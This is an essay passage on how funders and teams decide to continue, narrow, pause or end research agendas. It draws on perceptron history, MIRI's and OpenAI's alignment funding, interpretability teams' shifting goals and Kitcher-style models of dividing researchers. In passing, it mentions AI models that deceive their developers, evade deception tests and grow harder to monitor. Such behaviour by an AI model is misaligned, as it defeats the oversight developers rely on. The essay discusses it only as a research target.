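The dates do not fit that story well. For *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved and found that two of the three main American groups had given up by about 1966. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had "tried, and tried, and tried" to train several layers and failed, while its training rule for a single layer was working very well in antennas. Engineers later used that rule in modems and to cancel echoes on telephone lines. The group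 at Stanford Research Institute was stuck on the same problem and running out of money, so it turned to building a robot using the rival approach, symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to rules.

Rosenblatt carried on, but could not get the money for a large machine. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research recalled that its grants were around $40,000 or $50,000, while the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, could give millions. Rosenblatt never won ARPA's support, and Denicoff was sure he had lacked it well before the book appeared. A Cornell colleague blamed the loss of Rosenblatt's remaining money on the Mansfield Amendment, a rule in the 1970 defence budget requiring research to be directly relevant to a military need. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

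In a later article, Olazaran argued that people accepted the case against all neural networks because symbolic AI had become the established approach, with funding and authority. He has a point, since a proof about one layer could not show that several layers were hopeless. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, made the same complaint in 1970. But Olazaran writes as a sociologist who expects scientific disputes to end for social reasons, and his own interviews suggest a simpler explanation for the first two departures: the researchers had a hard technical problem they had no idea how to solve, and something better to do.

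Back-propagation became the widely used solution in the 1980s. It calculates how a small change in each weight would change the network's final error, then adjusts all the layers at once. This requires units whose output varies smoothly, but the units of the 1960s switched between two values, so a small change in a weight usually left the output unchanged. Even with back-propagation, neural networks did not take over image recognition until 2012, when researchers used graphics processors to train one with about 60 million weights on 1.2 million photographs.

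Rosenblatt was right that layered networks could learn, but a bigger budget in 1966 would probably not have helped him train one much sooner. Marshall Yovits, who had funded him at the Office of Naval Research, thought a large machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the time. Looking for the missing training method, however, required a few salaries and little hardware. Minsky and Papert themselves called testing their judgement about further layers "an important research problem". A funder who took that seriously could have closed the hardware projects and kept paying a few people to work on the question. Some researchers did continue through the 1970s, more of them in Europe than in America, but they were far from the main centres of AI.

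### MIRI's income and its research

In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned a review of five papers or results that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) considered among its best. According to a summary of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), the funder's advisers saw little promise in MIRI's agent foundations agenda compared with other research. They agreed that the agenda would probably not help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, partly because MIRI had described the alignment problem early and might improve.

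The grants to MIRI then grew. Open Philanthropy (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years. The foundation Good Ventures, which supplies much of Open Philanthropy's money, lists a further $2.65 million over two years from 2019. In April 2020 MIRI (2020) announced its largest grant until then, $7.7 million over two years. That grant and the rest of the 2019 grant together came to $4.38 million a year, or about 60% of MIRI's expected budget.

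| Year | Grants and spending | MIRI's account of its main research |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Grant of $3.75 million over three years | New directions begin |
| 2019 | Grant of $2.65 million over two years | Steady progress, disappointing concrete results |
| 2020 | Grant of $7.7 million over two years; spending just above $7.4 million | "Largely failed" |

MIRI spent more in 2020 than the roughly $6.8 million it had expected, mostly because of moving staff and taking precautions during the pandemic. It had received about $6.4 million by the end of the year and decided not to hold a formal fundraiser. Longterm Wiki's *MIRI (Machine Intelligence Research Institute)*, which draws on tax filings, lists revenue of $25.6 million for 2021, partly because Vitalik Buterin donated several million dollars' worth of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. By 2024 revenue had fallen to $1.5 million, against expenses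 of $6.5 million.

A donor who judged MIRI's research by its income would have thought the research was going better every year until 2021. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI about three times as much per year in its 2020 grant as in its 2017 one, but wrote that its view of the case for and against supporting MIRI was much the same. It set the amount by combining the judgements of a committee. The detailed public review covered papers from 2015 and 2016, but MIRI's largest effort by 2020 was the private research it had begun in 2017. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) dates its $6.2 million share of the grant to February, ten months before MIRI reported the failure of that private research.

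Some of the money came through Open Philanthropy's partnership with Ben Delo, a founder of a cryptocurrency exchange. Open Philanthropy later dropped the partnership (MIRI, 2020), another change with no evident connection to the quality of MIRI's research.

Open Philanthropy was supporting the whole organisation, which could use the money for other work, so the project's failure doesn't by itself make the grant a mistake. The arrangement may also have made it easier for MIRI to be honest that its main project had failed, because it could say so without losing the next year's salaries. The drawback is that nobody outside MIRI had to decide whether the 2017 research deserved another year.

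### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) within four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike were to lead it. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a very large scale.

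The team published its first main result that December. It had a weak model, GPT-2, supervise the training of a much stronger one, GPT-4, to imitate how people will have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. On language tasks, the trained GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, well above GPT-2. The method worked less well on other tasks, and the team described it as a proof of concept, but it was a reasonable start for five months' work.

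In May 2024, ten months into the team's planned four years, Sutskever and Leike resigned within a day of each other, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had become secondary to products. *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything like the promised fifth. The company's leadership had also split in November 2023, when Sutskever joined the board members who briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive.

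None of this is evidence about whether AI systems can do alignment research or whether weak supervisors can train strong models. Leike joined Anthropic the same month to work on the same questions. It also doesn't show that the team would have succeeded, since the team never had the resources its plan assumed. The agenda depended on the company continuing to supply computing power, an assumption that had nothing to do with machine learning. OpenAI had published no schedule for supplying it, so outsiders could not see the company falling behind.

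### Why money and merit come apart

Funders usually award grants for a team's past work. A three-year grant awarded for a good paper may fund two years of disappointing work before anyone reconsiders the grant. The money can also fund different work, as at MIRI, where the agenda that reviewers had examined was no longer the main one.

When there are only a few funders, one funder's change of priorities can look like the whole field's judgment. If Open Philanthropy had left MIRI in 2020 for any reason, MIRI would have lost more than half of its expected budget. Both sides of the perceptron dispute also had military funding. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, the Navy funded Rosenblatt's laboratory, and the Navy and the Air Force supported Minsky's early work, so a change in what the military wanted could affect both sides.

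Researchers know their own work best, but their jobs and reputations depend on it. Their rivals have a conflict of interest too. Papert later acknowledged that part of the drive behind *Perceptrons* came from seeing "funding and research energy" go to what he considered misleading uses of neural networks. The book's proofs were correct, and anyone could check them. Readers most needed to know about the rivalry when weighing the book's judgement about adding more layers to the networks.

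People tend to put more into a project that is doing badly if they chose it themselves. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play an executive dividing a company's research money. Half chose which of two divisions would get the first $10 million, and the other half were told that a predecessor had chosen. Staw then told them how that division had done and gave them another $20 million to divide. When the division had done badly, students who had chosen it gave it $13.07 million on average, and those who had inherited the choice gave it $8.89 million. When it had done well, the averages were $9.18 million and $8.35 million.

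Both groups had the same information about the failure, so the group that had made the first decision gave the extra $4 million because it had made that decision. Giving more to a struggling division may still be reasonable, since the division may need the money. The participants were students allocating imaginary money, and a programme officer who has spent three years defending a grant in front of colleagues probably has stronger reasons than they did to go on defending it.

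Funding also follows fashion. Colin Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, describes AI as a promising technology in the late 1950s, the 1980s and today, with periods of pessimism and low funding between. Denicoff saw this from inside a funding agency, where the total budget seldom grew and each exciting new field displaced something else. He also heard many disappointed researchers ask for "one more year" or one more million dollars. Some may have been right, but he had no good way to tell which.

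Many agendas end without anyone recording it. A funder does not renew, a student chooses another subject, or a company reassigns a team. Rosenblatt's last perceptron, Tobermory, was supposed to see, hear and speak, but Olazaran had to piece together what became of it from interviews and letters. This gives later funders a distorted picture. They hear about abandoned ideas that someone revived, because success makes people look into an idea's history, but hear much less about the ones that deserved to end.

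### What a funder can do

A funder can pay in stages, releasing each part of a grant only when the team reaches a milestone. Suppose an agenda needs $6 million, has a 10% chance of being viable, and will succeed if it is viable and fully funded. The funder could pay everything at once, or pay $2 million now and the other $4 million only if the team reaches a milestone. The benefit of paying in stages depends on how well the milestone separates viable agendas from unviable ones.

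| Milestone | Chance of passing if viable / if unviable | Expected cost | Chance of success | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $6.0 million | 10% | $60 million |
| Sharp | 80% / 20% | $3.0 million | 8% | $38 million |
| Easy | 99% / 70% | $4.9 million | 9.9% | $50 million |
| Vague | 60% / 50% | $4.0 million | 6% | $67 million |

The sharp milestone gives the best value, but it ends a fifth of the viable agendas. If nobody else is working on the same idea, the funder may prefer the easy milestone, which ends almost no viable agendas. Paying everything at once is better than using a vague milestone, which saves money mostly by stopping agendas more or less at random.

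Funding in stages also has drawbacks that the table leaves out. Good people may not take a job with only one year's funding, and a team may choose work because it will produce something by the review date. Longer stages help with both problems, as does a guaranteed period of pay after a failed review. But because ARIA ran its competition in stages, it could cancel an £18 million phase after paying only for the preparation of proposals.

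Outside reviewers are most useful when the funder gives them a narrow question. ALPAC could assess cost and readability well because it had prices and test results. It had much less evidence for estimating how soon the underlying science would advance. For an alignment agenda, a funder might ask reviewers whether a result beats the best simple method, or whether a stated obstacle blocks the plan, and ask separately how much the result would matter. It should avoid reviewers who compete for the same money or, if there are too few others, publish their interests alongside their opinions. Staw's experiment suggests that whoever approved the first grant should not decide alone whether to renew it.

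A funder can explain why it is ending its support. Open Philanthropy once gave a group called Future of Research $150,000 as an "exit grant" while the group looked for other support. The group had previously received $300,000 over two years, so the grant amounted to about one more year at the same rate. According to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Research*, Open Philanthropy explained that it had moved away from the field and no longer felt able to evaluate the work. This explanation allowed other donors to see that the departure was not a judgement on the group's results.

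Paying for a published account of what failed is probably the cheapest of these measures. A funder could withhold the last 5% of a grant until the team has described what it tried, what it expected and what happened, and then pay it whatever the results. ARC did something similar when it supported a departing critic in writing up his objections. In 1962 Rosenblatt published a list of fifteen unsolved problems with perceptrons, including how to train the earlier layers of connections, so anyone who returned to the subject twenty years later could see where he had got stuck.

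## Choosing between narrowing, pausing and stopping

Rosenblatt's funders could have closed his hardware projects and kept paying a few people to look for a training method. Most teams with a stalled agenda have a similar choice, because the evidence rarely counts against every part equally. For each part, a team can ask which response the evidence supports and what would show that response to be a mistake.

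| Pattern of evidence | Response it best supports | What would count against that response |
|---|---|---|
| The team meets its milestones, or misses only those that a sound agenda would often miss | Continue | The team chose the milestones after seeing the results |
| A second team makes progress with the same plan | Continue with better management or different staff | The second team gets stuck soon afterwards |
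| Nobody can say why the work has stalled | Spend a few weeks finding out | The team has already had one such period |
| A simpler method does the job better | Keep the purpose and change the method | The simpler method fails in the cases that matter most |
| A precise obstacle blocks part of the problem | Narrow to the part that remains open | Nobody needs that part, or the obstacle rarely occurs in practice |
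| The idea looks sound but will probably come too late | Narrow to a partial result that people could use sooner | Others will soon produce that result anyway |
| Progress depends on something the team cannot supply, such as a missing theorem or better AI | Pause | Nobody else is likely to supply it either |
| A load-bearing assumption fails a fair test | Abandon the work that depends on it | The test imposed conditions that the agenda does not need |
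| General AI progress will soon produce the same result | Abandon that part | People will not be able to check or trust the result |

Several patterns can apply at once. For example, Google DeepMind's interpretability team made separate decisions about its autoencoders and about full reverse-engineering, and could have been right about one and wrong about the other.

### Two kinds of narrowing

A team can narrow an agenda by changing its method or by choosing a less ambitious goal. Suppose it has been using autoencoders to catch models that lie about their intentions. It could switch to linear probes and keep the same goal, or it could continue building autoencoders but use them to catalogue the topics a small model recognises.

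In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, advises researchers whose exploratory work fails its two-week check to try either a different approach to the same problem or something else entirely. Neither option involves keeping the method and looking for an easier problem that suits it.

Lowering an agenda's goal is sometimes the right decision, but it can hide a failure. The team keeps its staff and tools, continues to publish, and meets its new goal, so nobody has to record that it missed the old one. Repeated concessions can also add up to a large loss. If a team revises its goal five times and gives up 30% of the remaining value each time, the final goal is worth about 17% of the original, although nobody decided to give up that much.

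Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, describes something similar in *What just happened?* (2026). Around 2018, researchers had several proposals for supervising AI systems more capable than people, including debate. Some of them justified their work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, as a first step towards such supervision. The technique did far better than the plan that had justified it. All three leading AI companies used it to build chatbots, but according to Ngo the next step more or less never came. He overstates this, since research on debate continued and, as he acknowledges, has produced theorems.

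To detect this, an assessor can collect the team's successive statements of its goal from grant applications, announcements and the introductions to papers, and put them in order of date. An invented team's statements might look like this:

| Year | Stated goal | Systems it concerns | What people could do with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Use autoencoders to certify that a model is not deceiving its developers | Future models | Decide whether to release a model |
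| 2024 | Use autoencoders to find the features a model uses when it deceives | The best current models | Watch for some kinds of deception |
| 2025 | Use autoencoders to find readable features | Mid-sized models | Explore how a model works |
| 2026 | Build autoencoders with lower reconstruction error | Small models | Compare autoencoders |

Each goal follows fairly sensibly from the one before, but the team could fully achieve the last one without learning anything about deception. A simple check is to cross out the method in each statement of the goal and see whether the rest stays the same. Here only the autoencoders stay the same from year to year, which suggests that the team kept its method and settled for a less ambitious goal. The assessor should also check whether each change came soon after a disappointing result, and whether the team announced it.

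Ngo's earlier *Defining alignment research* suggests also checking whether the work still focuses on the worst that a model might do, and whether it still tries to understand networks in a principled way or only to make them work. The invented team stopped promising anything about the worst case after its first year.

DeepMind's change of course is harder to classify. The team lowered its goal for interpretability, but relative to its wider aim of making AI safe, it changed only the means. Almost any change passes a test that broad, so it also matters how the new work is supposed to lead to safer AI. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* points out that ambitious interpretability might one day guarantee that an AI honestly reports its beliefs, and asks what the pragmatic version offers instead, or whether it only strengthens existing strategies.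 The team partly answers this by expecting each focused project to name the safety problem that its task represents. Strengthening existing strategies may also be very valuable, but funders should know whether they are paying for that or for work that might one day provide a guarantee.

### Does the field lower its ambitions too readily?

John Wentworth argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that the field drifts towards easy problems even if nobody intends it. He imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of the tampered cameras, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to governance. Bob spends the same time on debate and produces some small but tangible results, so he stays and funders keep paying him. Funders can easily see that Bob is producing something, but it is very hard to measure whether his work will help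 humanity survive.

This effect could be strong. Suppose 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and each year 80% of those on hard problems leave but only 20% of those on easy ones do. After two years, 2 people would still be working on hard problems and 32 on easy ones, whether or not the easy problems matter.

Wentworth also thinks individuals avoid hard problems without noticing. A researcher glimpses the central difficulty, doesn't see how to begin, and within seconds turns back to something easier. They justify this later, for instance by saying that the easier version will make useful progress at the margin, or that near-term AI will solve the rest.

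Alice acted as a good stopping condition would have required. If everyone working on a hard problem does the same and nobody replaces them, the field can abandon the problem even if nobody judged it unimportant. A funder about to end an agenda should therefore find out who else is working on the problem.

Wentworth's essay is more useful for explaining drift than for showing that it has happened. Wentworth assumes that most current work is irrelevant, and concedes that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. Debate is also an awkward example of an easy problem, because people working on it discovered obfuscated arguments, one of the field's more precisely described difficulties.

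Ngo's complaint is more about researchers' aims. *What just happened?* argues that the standard for calling something alignment research has fallen so far that the term is no longer worth rallying around. Ngo has also objected that many people in the field have stopped trying to make models more aligned and instead do work that would help mainly by influencing politicians and company leaders.

*PSA*, a short post from June 2026, makes a related point about how few groups work directly on aligning superintelligent AI. Its two authors could name only ARC, probably a newly announced organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered individuals. Much of the rest of the field was evaluating capabilities, assessing risks, or working on control and policy. The authors did not call this a mistake, and they later described their original title as needlessly provocative.

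One commenter on the post estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work. The commenter included research on supervising, testing and understanding current models, because many of its lessons would probably still matter for more powerful ones. The commenter considers ARC's work some of the most promising on scalable methods, but thinks it would be "a huge mistake" to conclude that incremental work does not help.

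Others who defend incremental work argue that most progress is incremental. Better monitoring or oversight could prevent a catastrophe even if nobody had solved alignment or could prove in advance that the method would work. Small improvements can also compound, so ten independent measures that each remove a tenth of the remaining risk would together remove about 65% of the original risk. Ngo accepts that such work may reduce risk but thinks this depends on luck, and would prefer research that lets people know beforehand whether they are safe.

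Much of this disagreement is about whether methods built for current models will carry over to far more capable ones. Researchers can test part of this by running a finished monitor or lie detector, unchanged, on each new generation of models. The results would favour the defenders of incremental work if the tool kept working or needed only small repairs, and Wentworth and Ngo if seemingly unrelated methods all failed at about the same level of capability. The evidence so far is mixed. Improvised methods have lasted longer than some people expected, but the UK's AI Security Institute has found that models are becoming harder to monitor. Even the commenter who defended incremental work sees a real chance that it will fail during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself.

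Wentworth's view also implies that people with about the technical ability of a physics postdoc can find a way to start on problems where most newcomers see none. A funder could test this prediction by paying a few such people for three years. Results that incremental researchers had to use would be good evidence for Wentworth's view. Elegant theory with no connection to any real system would count only modestly against the prediction, since hard problems take time.

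### A review with numbers

In a particular decision, this dispute mostly comes down to how much the lesser goal is worth compared with the greater one. Suppose a team set out to certify that models are not deceptive. It missed a sharp milestone, and the chance that its goal is achievable fell from 10% to 2.7%. If the goal is achievable, the team has a one-third chance of reaching it before the deadline:

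0.027 × 1/3 ≈ 0.9%

The team could instead build a dependable test for one kind of deception. It thinks this has a 30% chance of being achievable and, if so, a 60% chance of being ready in time:

0.30 × 0.60 = 18%

The test is 20 times as likely to succeed, so narrowing is the better choice if the test is worth more than a twentieth as much as full certification. For example, if certification would cut the risk of an AI takeover by four percentage points, the test would have to cut it by more than 0.2 points. Nanda's views have moved in the same direction, from "low chance of incredibly big deal" to "high chance of medium big deal", according to a summary of an interview that the podcast host Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025.

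Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change | Chance of certification | Chance of a working test | The test must be worth more than this share of certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 18% | 5% |
| The milestone was vague, so the miss lowered 10% only to about 8% | 2.7% | 18% | 15% |
| The assessor began at 50% instead of 10% | 6.7% | 18% | 37% |
| The team passed the milestone | 10.3% | 18% | 57% |
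| The test has only a 5% chance of being achievable | 0.9% | 3% | 30% |
| There is an 80% chance that others will build the test anyway | 0.9% | 3.6% (added by this team) | 25% |
| The average deadline falls from 4 years to 2 | 0.5% | 13% | 4% |

Halving the time left makes little difference to this choice. In the race model, it harms both projects, though the slow one more. The starting estimate, the quality of the milestone and the chance that somebody else will build the test all matter much more. A team that has spent weeks arguing about timelines might do better to ask other groups what they are building.

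The calculation assigns no value to unfinished work on certification. If that work also had a 5% chance of producing the test along the way, the threshold would rise from 5% to about 7%. The narrower goal must also be worth more than whatever else the same people could do. If certification is worth 100 units and the test 10, narrowing has an expected value of 1.8 units and continuing has 0.9. If they could produce 3 units elsewhere, they should do that instead.

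Reviewers can agree on every probability and still disagree about what to do. Someone who shares Wentworth's view might say that a capable deceiver would evade the test, so the test is worth only 1% as much as certification. The ambitious goal would then be clearly the better choice, despite its 0.9% chance of success. The team is badly placed to estimate the test's value, because a high estimate would justify keeping everybody's job, so the people who would use the test should estimate it instead.

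Test results can guide this choice only if the team says what the test is for. Hullman argues in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that calls for pragmatic research won't make it any clearer what works unless researchers formally define a "concrete task". Suppose a developer must decide whether to release a model that has a 5% chance of a dangerous flaw. Releasing a flawed model means a loss of 100 units, and holding back a safe one means a loss of 2. Without a test, the developer should hold the model back, because the expected loss is 1.9 units, compared with 5 for releasing it.

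If a test catches 80% of flaws and wrongly flags 10% of safe models, following it lowers the developer's expected loss to about 1.2 units. If it catches only 60% of flaws, the expected loss from following it is about 2.2 units, so the developer should hold the model back whatever the result. The test would then be worth nothing for this decision, even though catching 60% of flaws might look impressive in a paper. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post, objects to judging interpretability tools by a chosen metric. The objection is strongest when nobody has connected the metric to a decision.

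Pausing can preserve some of the ambitious goal's value. Suppose there is a 2.7% chance that certification is achievable, and a 10% chance that someone outside the team will publish a result within a year that raises this to 20%. If the team waits the full year, its chance of finishing in time falls from 33% to about 26%, because the deadline may come first. The paused agenda then has about a 0.5% chance of success (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.26), which is more than half the original 0.9%, and the staff can spend the year on something else. But if nobody outside the team is working on the problem, pausing will probably amount to abandoning the agenda.

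### What to publish and keep

In Wentworth's story, Alice learns why her problem is hard and takes that knowledge with her when she leaves. If she spent two weeks writing it down, the next newcomer could start from what she learned. A team that stops should publish an account of its work, including any explanations for the failure that it could not rule out.

*Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (Shimi, 2022) gives a good reason to make this effort. Shimi would not bet on any current alignment proposal and expects many to change direction or end, but wants more work on them because each may produce something useful. For example, Shimi disagreed with ARC's constraints on the problem of eliciting latent knowledge and with every proposed solution, but thought people had learned from trying to solve it or explain why they could not. Later researchers can learn from such a mistake only if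 they can find a description of it.

Ngo wants researchers to say publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and to admit when those beliefs turn out to be false or when they start relying on different ones. Ngo prefers individual statements because group statements tend to leave nobody accountable. A closing report could therefore include a short signed opinion from each senior researcher, especially if they disagree about why the work failed.

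The team should keep any result that does not depend on the failed assumption. Datasets, baselines and test procedures often remain useful after the method that prompted them has failed. Before people leave, someone outside the team should try to reproduce one important result using only the archive. This might take a few days, and it will show what the team forgot to write down.

Some tools are better kept private, so a team closing a project should ask whether its tools would do more to make AI powerful than to make it safe. If so, it can publish the findings without the code. For example, OpenAI's WebGPT, a language model that could browse the web, attracted alignment researchers partly because people argued that a model able to look things up would be more honest. But Ngo's understanding is that ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code.

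### Restart conditions

A restart condition should describe an event that an outsider could recognise, and specify who will check for it, how often, and what small piece of work will follow. Google DeepMind's conditions for returning to autoencoders were too general, since people could argue for years about whether a new result met them.

A more precise version might be that an autoencoder beats the best simple probe on unfamiliar data in at least three of five datasets chosen by someone outside the team. If that happened, two people would spend three months checking whether the result held for a larger model, and the team would not have to restart the whole agenda at once.

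It helps to write a separate restart condition for each plausible cause of the failure. If the tool may have been at fault, a better tool would be a reason to revisit the larger goal. The 2026 evidence that many neurons are readable without autoencoders might have met such a condition for reverse-engineering. If the problem was too little time, the condition could be an international slowdown in AI development, or AI agents that can complete a named part of the work. A new grant is not a good restart condition by itself, because it pays for the work without making the idea any more likely to be right.

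Every pause should also have an end date, perhaps two years away. If the conditions for resuming haven't been met by then, the team should announce that it has abandoned the agenda. Otherwise other researchers may avoid the problem because they think the team is about to return to it.

### Reviewers and staff

Three or four people are enough to review most of these decisions. At least one should still believe in the agenda, and at least one should be a likely user of its results. Each should write down estimates before hearing the others', so that the most senior person doesn't sway everyone else's. If the decision depends on which estimates within their range are right, they can look for evidence they could get within a few weeks. If no such evidence exists, they should lean towards the option that is easier to reverse. That is usually pausing rather than abandoning, provided that someone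 keeps the tools working and stays in touch with the people who know how to use them.

Staff need several months' notice with pay, including time to write up the work. If the money stops on the day of the decision, the people with the best job offers will leave first, and they may be the only ones who can explain what happened.

Researchers need credit for stopping. A researcher who commented on *What just happened?* recalled that in early 2023 a small group noticed several ways to make language models more capable, wrote nothing about them, and went on with its theoretical work. The group got almost no credit for holding back, and had trouble keeping people and finding money. Researchers who end an unpromising project early face much the same problem, because they have less to show than colleagues who carried on. A manager can treat a clear account of a failed project as a real result in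 promotions and references, and should tell staff so before the project begins.

Some staff may still think the agenda will work. If the organisation can afford it, one of them could continue part-time for a year, with a new written milestone and stopping condition. That person would also be well placed to watch for the restart conditions, though somebody less attached to the agenda should decide whether a new result meets them.

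## Moving people and money to other safety approaches

When a team narrows or ends an agenda, it frees some of its people and money for other work. Each researcher might sensibly move to whichever approach seems most likely to succeed, but if they all choose the same one, the field has nothing to fall back on if it fails. Philosophers of science have built simple models to estimate how many people should stay with an approach that most of them think is second best.

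### Kitcher's chemists

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) imagines a community of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs of it, or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that the photographs are more likely to work, so every chemist uses them. The chemists "are still working on the problem," because only model-building could have solved it.

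Kitcher gives each method a return function, which is the chance that the method succeeds if *n* people work on it. In his simplest version this is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the chance of success with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly the chance approaches p as people are added. Each new person adds less than the one before, so the hundredth person on the better method may add almost nothing there but could make a real difference to a worse method that has only a few people.

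A chemist who asks only which method is better will never notice that the community may benefit if someone works on the weaker one. Laudan distinguished believing an idea from pursuing it, but Kitcher does not think this distinction solves the problem by itself. Someone who only wants to reach the truth personally has no obvious reason to work on the weaker idea. They do have a reason if they care whether the whole community succeeds.

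### Dividing 100 researchers

Suppose a field has 100 researchers and two approaches. With *n* people, approach A succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − e^(−n/20)) and approach B with probability 0.2(1 − e^(−n/20)), so 20 people take either one to 63% of its ceiling. The two succeed or fail independently, and the field needs only one success. If a and b are the two probabilities, the chance of at least one success is

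1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

Setting the derivative to zero gives a simple rule for the best number of people on A:

50 + 10 ln(odds of A / odds of B)

A's ceiling of 0.6 gives odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and B's ceiling of 0.2 gives odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The ratio of these odds is 6, so the best split is 68 people on A and 32 on B. This gives a 64.7% chance of at least one success, compared with 59.6% if all 100 work on A.

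A disappointing result is usually a reason to shrink an approach before it is a reason to end it. Suppose such a result lowers B's ceiling from 0.2 to 0.05. The best split still gives B 16 or 17 people, about half as many as before. B should lose its last researcher only when its ceiling falls to about 0.01.

The answer also depends on whether the approaches tend to fail together:

| How the two approaches are related | B's ceiling | People on A | People on B | Chance of at least one success |
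|---|---|---|---|---|
| They never both succeed | 0.20 | 61 | 39 | 74.3% |
| They are independent | 0.20 | 68 | 32 | 64.7% |
| Both need one assumption that is 70% likely to hold, and are otherwise independent | 0.20 | 77 | 23 | 60.9% |
| They are independent | 0.05 | 84 | 16 | 60.2% |
| B can succeed only when A does | 0.20 | 100 | 0 | 59.6% |

In the last row, B is as promising as it was at the start, but it should get no researchers because it never helps when A fails. A funder can therefore have a good reason to close an agenda that nothing has gone wrong with, if it turns out to depend on the same assumption as a stronger one.

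In the table, with a ceiling of 0.05, B's 16 people raise the chance of success by only 0.6 percentage points. Closing B, rather than shrinking it, would be reasonable if a third approach could use those people better, or if B needs equipment too expensive to justify for a team of 16. The model assumes that people are interchangeable and that a small team gets as much done per person as a large one.

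### Does ambition divide the work well?

Nobody assigns alignment researchers to agendas, so it matters whether their own motives lead them to divide up well among the agendas. Kitcher thought that selfish motives might do better than pure ones. Suppose whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. Each person using a crowded method then has a low chance of winning, so some will leave for the less popular one.

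Kitcher assumed for simplicity that the two methods never both succeed, as in the first row of the table. On that assumption, prize-seekers would settle with 85 people on A and 15 on B, giving a 69.7% chance of success. This is worse than the best possible 74.3% but much better than the 59.6% that high-minded researchers would get by all choosing A.

Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, developed this into a defence of the priority rule, which gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to the first person to make it and almost none to others who were close. He argues that this apparently unfair rule allocates effort efficiently when a second success would add little to the first.

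The main criticism of these models is that they assume everyone knows how many people are working on each project and how each project responds to extra staff. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) simulated 500 scientists choosing between two equally valuable projects, the harder of which needed more people. They rewarded scientists for how much each added to a project's chance of success. With full information, the scientists divided themselves well between the projects. When each could see only colleagues within about half the distance needed to see everyone, most chose the easier project. When they could see less than about 30% of that distance, nobody chose the harder one.

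Scientists who cannot see most of their colleagues underestimate how many people work on the easy project, so they overestimate how much they would add to it. Muldoon and Weisberg expect the resulting crowding to get worse when scientists are rewarded for being first. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, adds that such rewards discourage scientists from repeating each other's experiments, and that Strevens implicitly assumes the first result is correct when he defends them.

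Strevens's condition also fits alignment poorly. A second proof of a theorem adds little, but a second way to catch a deceptive model could be very valuable if the first stops working on the next model. If the first successful method gets all the credit, too few people will tend to work on the second.

Muldoon and Weisberg's result suggests that publishing how many people work on each agenda would be an inexpensive remedy. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety partly does this, with estimates for agendas such as pragmatic interpretability. Someone leaving an agenda could use these figures to look for promising work that is short of people.

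### When people should move together

Some approaches achieve very little until enough people work on them. Kitcher's second return function rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Suppose A and B keep their ceilings of 0.6 and 0.2, but each needs 20 people to reach its ceiling. Ten people would achieve half of what 20 could, and one person would achieve less than 1%.

If all 100 people work on A, each has a 0.6% chance of the prize. Anyone who moves to B alone has about a 0.15% chance, so nobody moves. If five people move together, each has about a 0.63% chance, which is slightly better than staying. Others then gain by joining them, until B has 25 people and both approaches are at their ceilings.

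Kitcher concluded that laboratory directors who can take their students with them may make science more flexible. A funder closing an alignment agenda therefore has a reason to offer a few of its staff a joint grant for new work instead of helping each find a separate job. This reason is strongest when the new work needs several kinds of expertise, such as an experiment that involves training models, designing tests and managing human judges, and weaker for theorists, who can often start alone.

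### Can sharing evidence make a field give up too early?

Kevin Zollman's 2010 model simulates scientists learning which of two methods is better while using them. One method works 50% of the time and the other 49.9%. Each round, every scientist uses whichever method currently looks better to them, observes the results of 1,000 trials, and sees some colleagues' results.

An unlucky run of results can make the better method look worse. If everyone sees those results, they may all switch to the worse method, and then nobody produces the evidence that would correct the mistake. In Zollman's simulations, groups in which each scientist heard from only two neighbours settled on the better method more often than groups in which everyone heard from everyone, but they took longer to decide.

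Stubbornness can have the same benefit. When the scientists began with strong opinions, the fully connected groups did best, because no single result persuaded everyone and the evidence eventually reached them all. Scientists who were both stubborn and isolated often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a field needs to maintain a variety of approaches long enough to test them properly, but not indefinitely.

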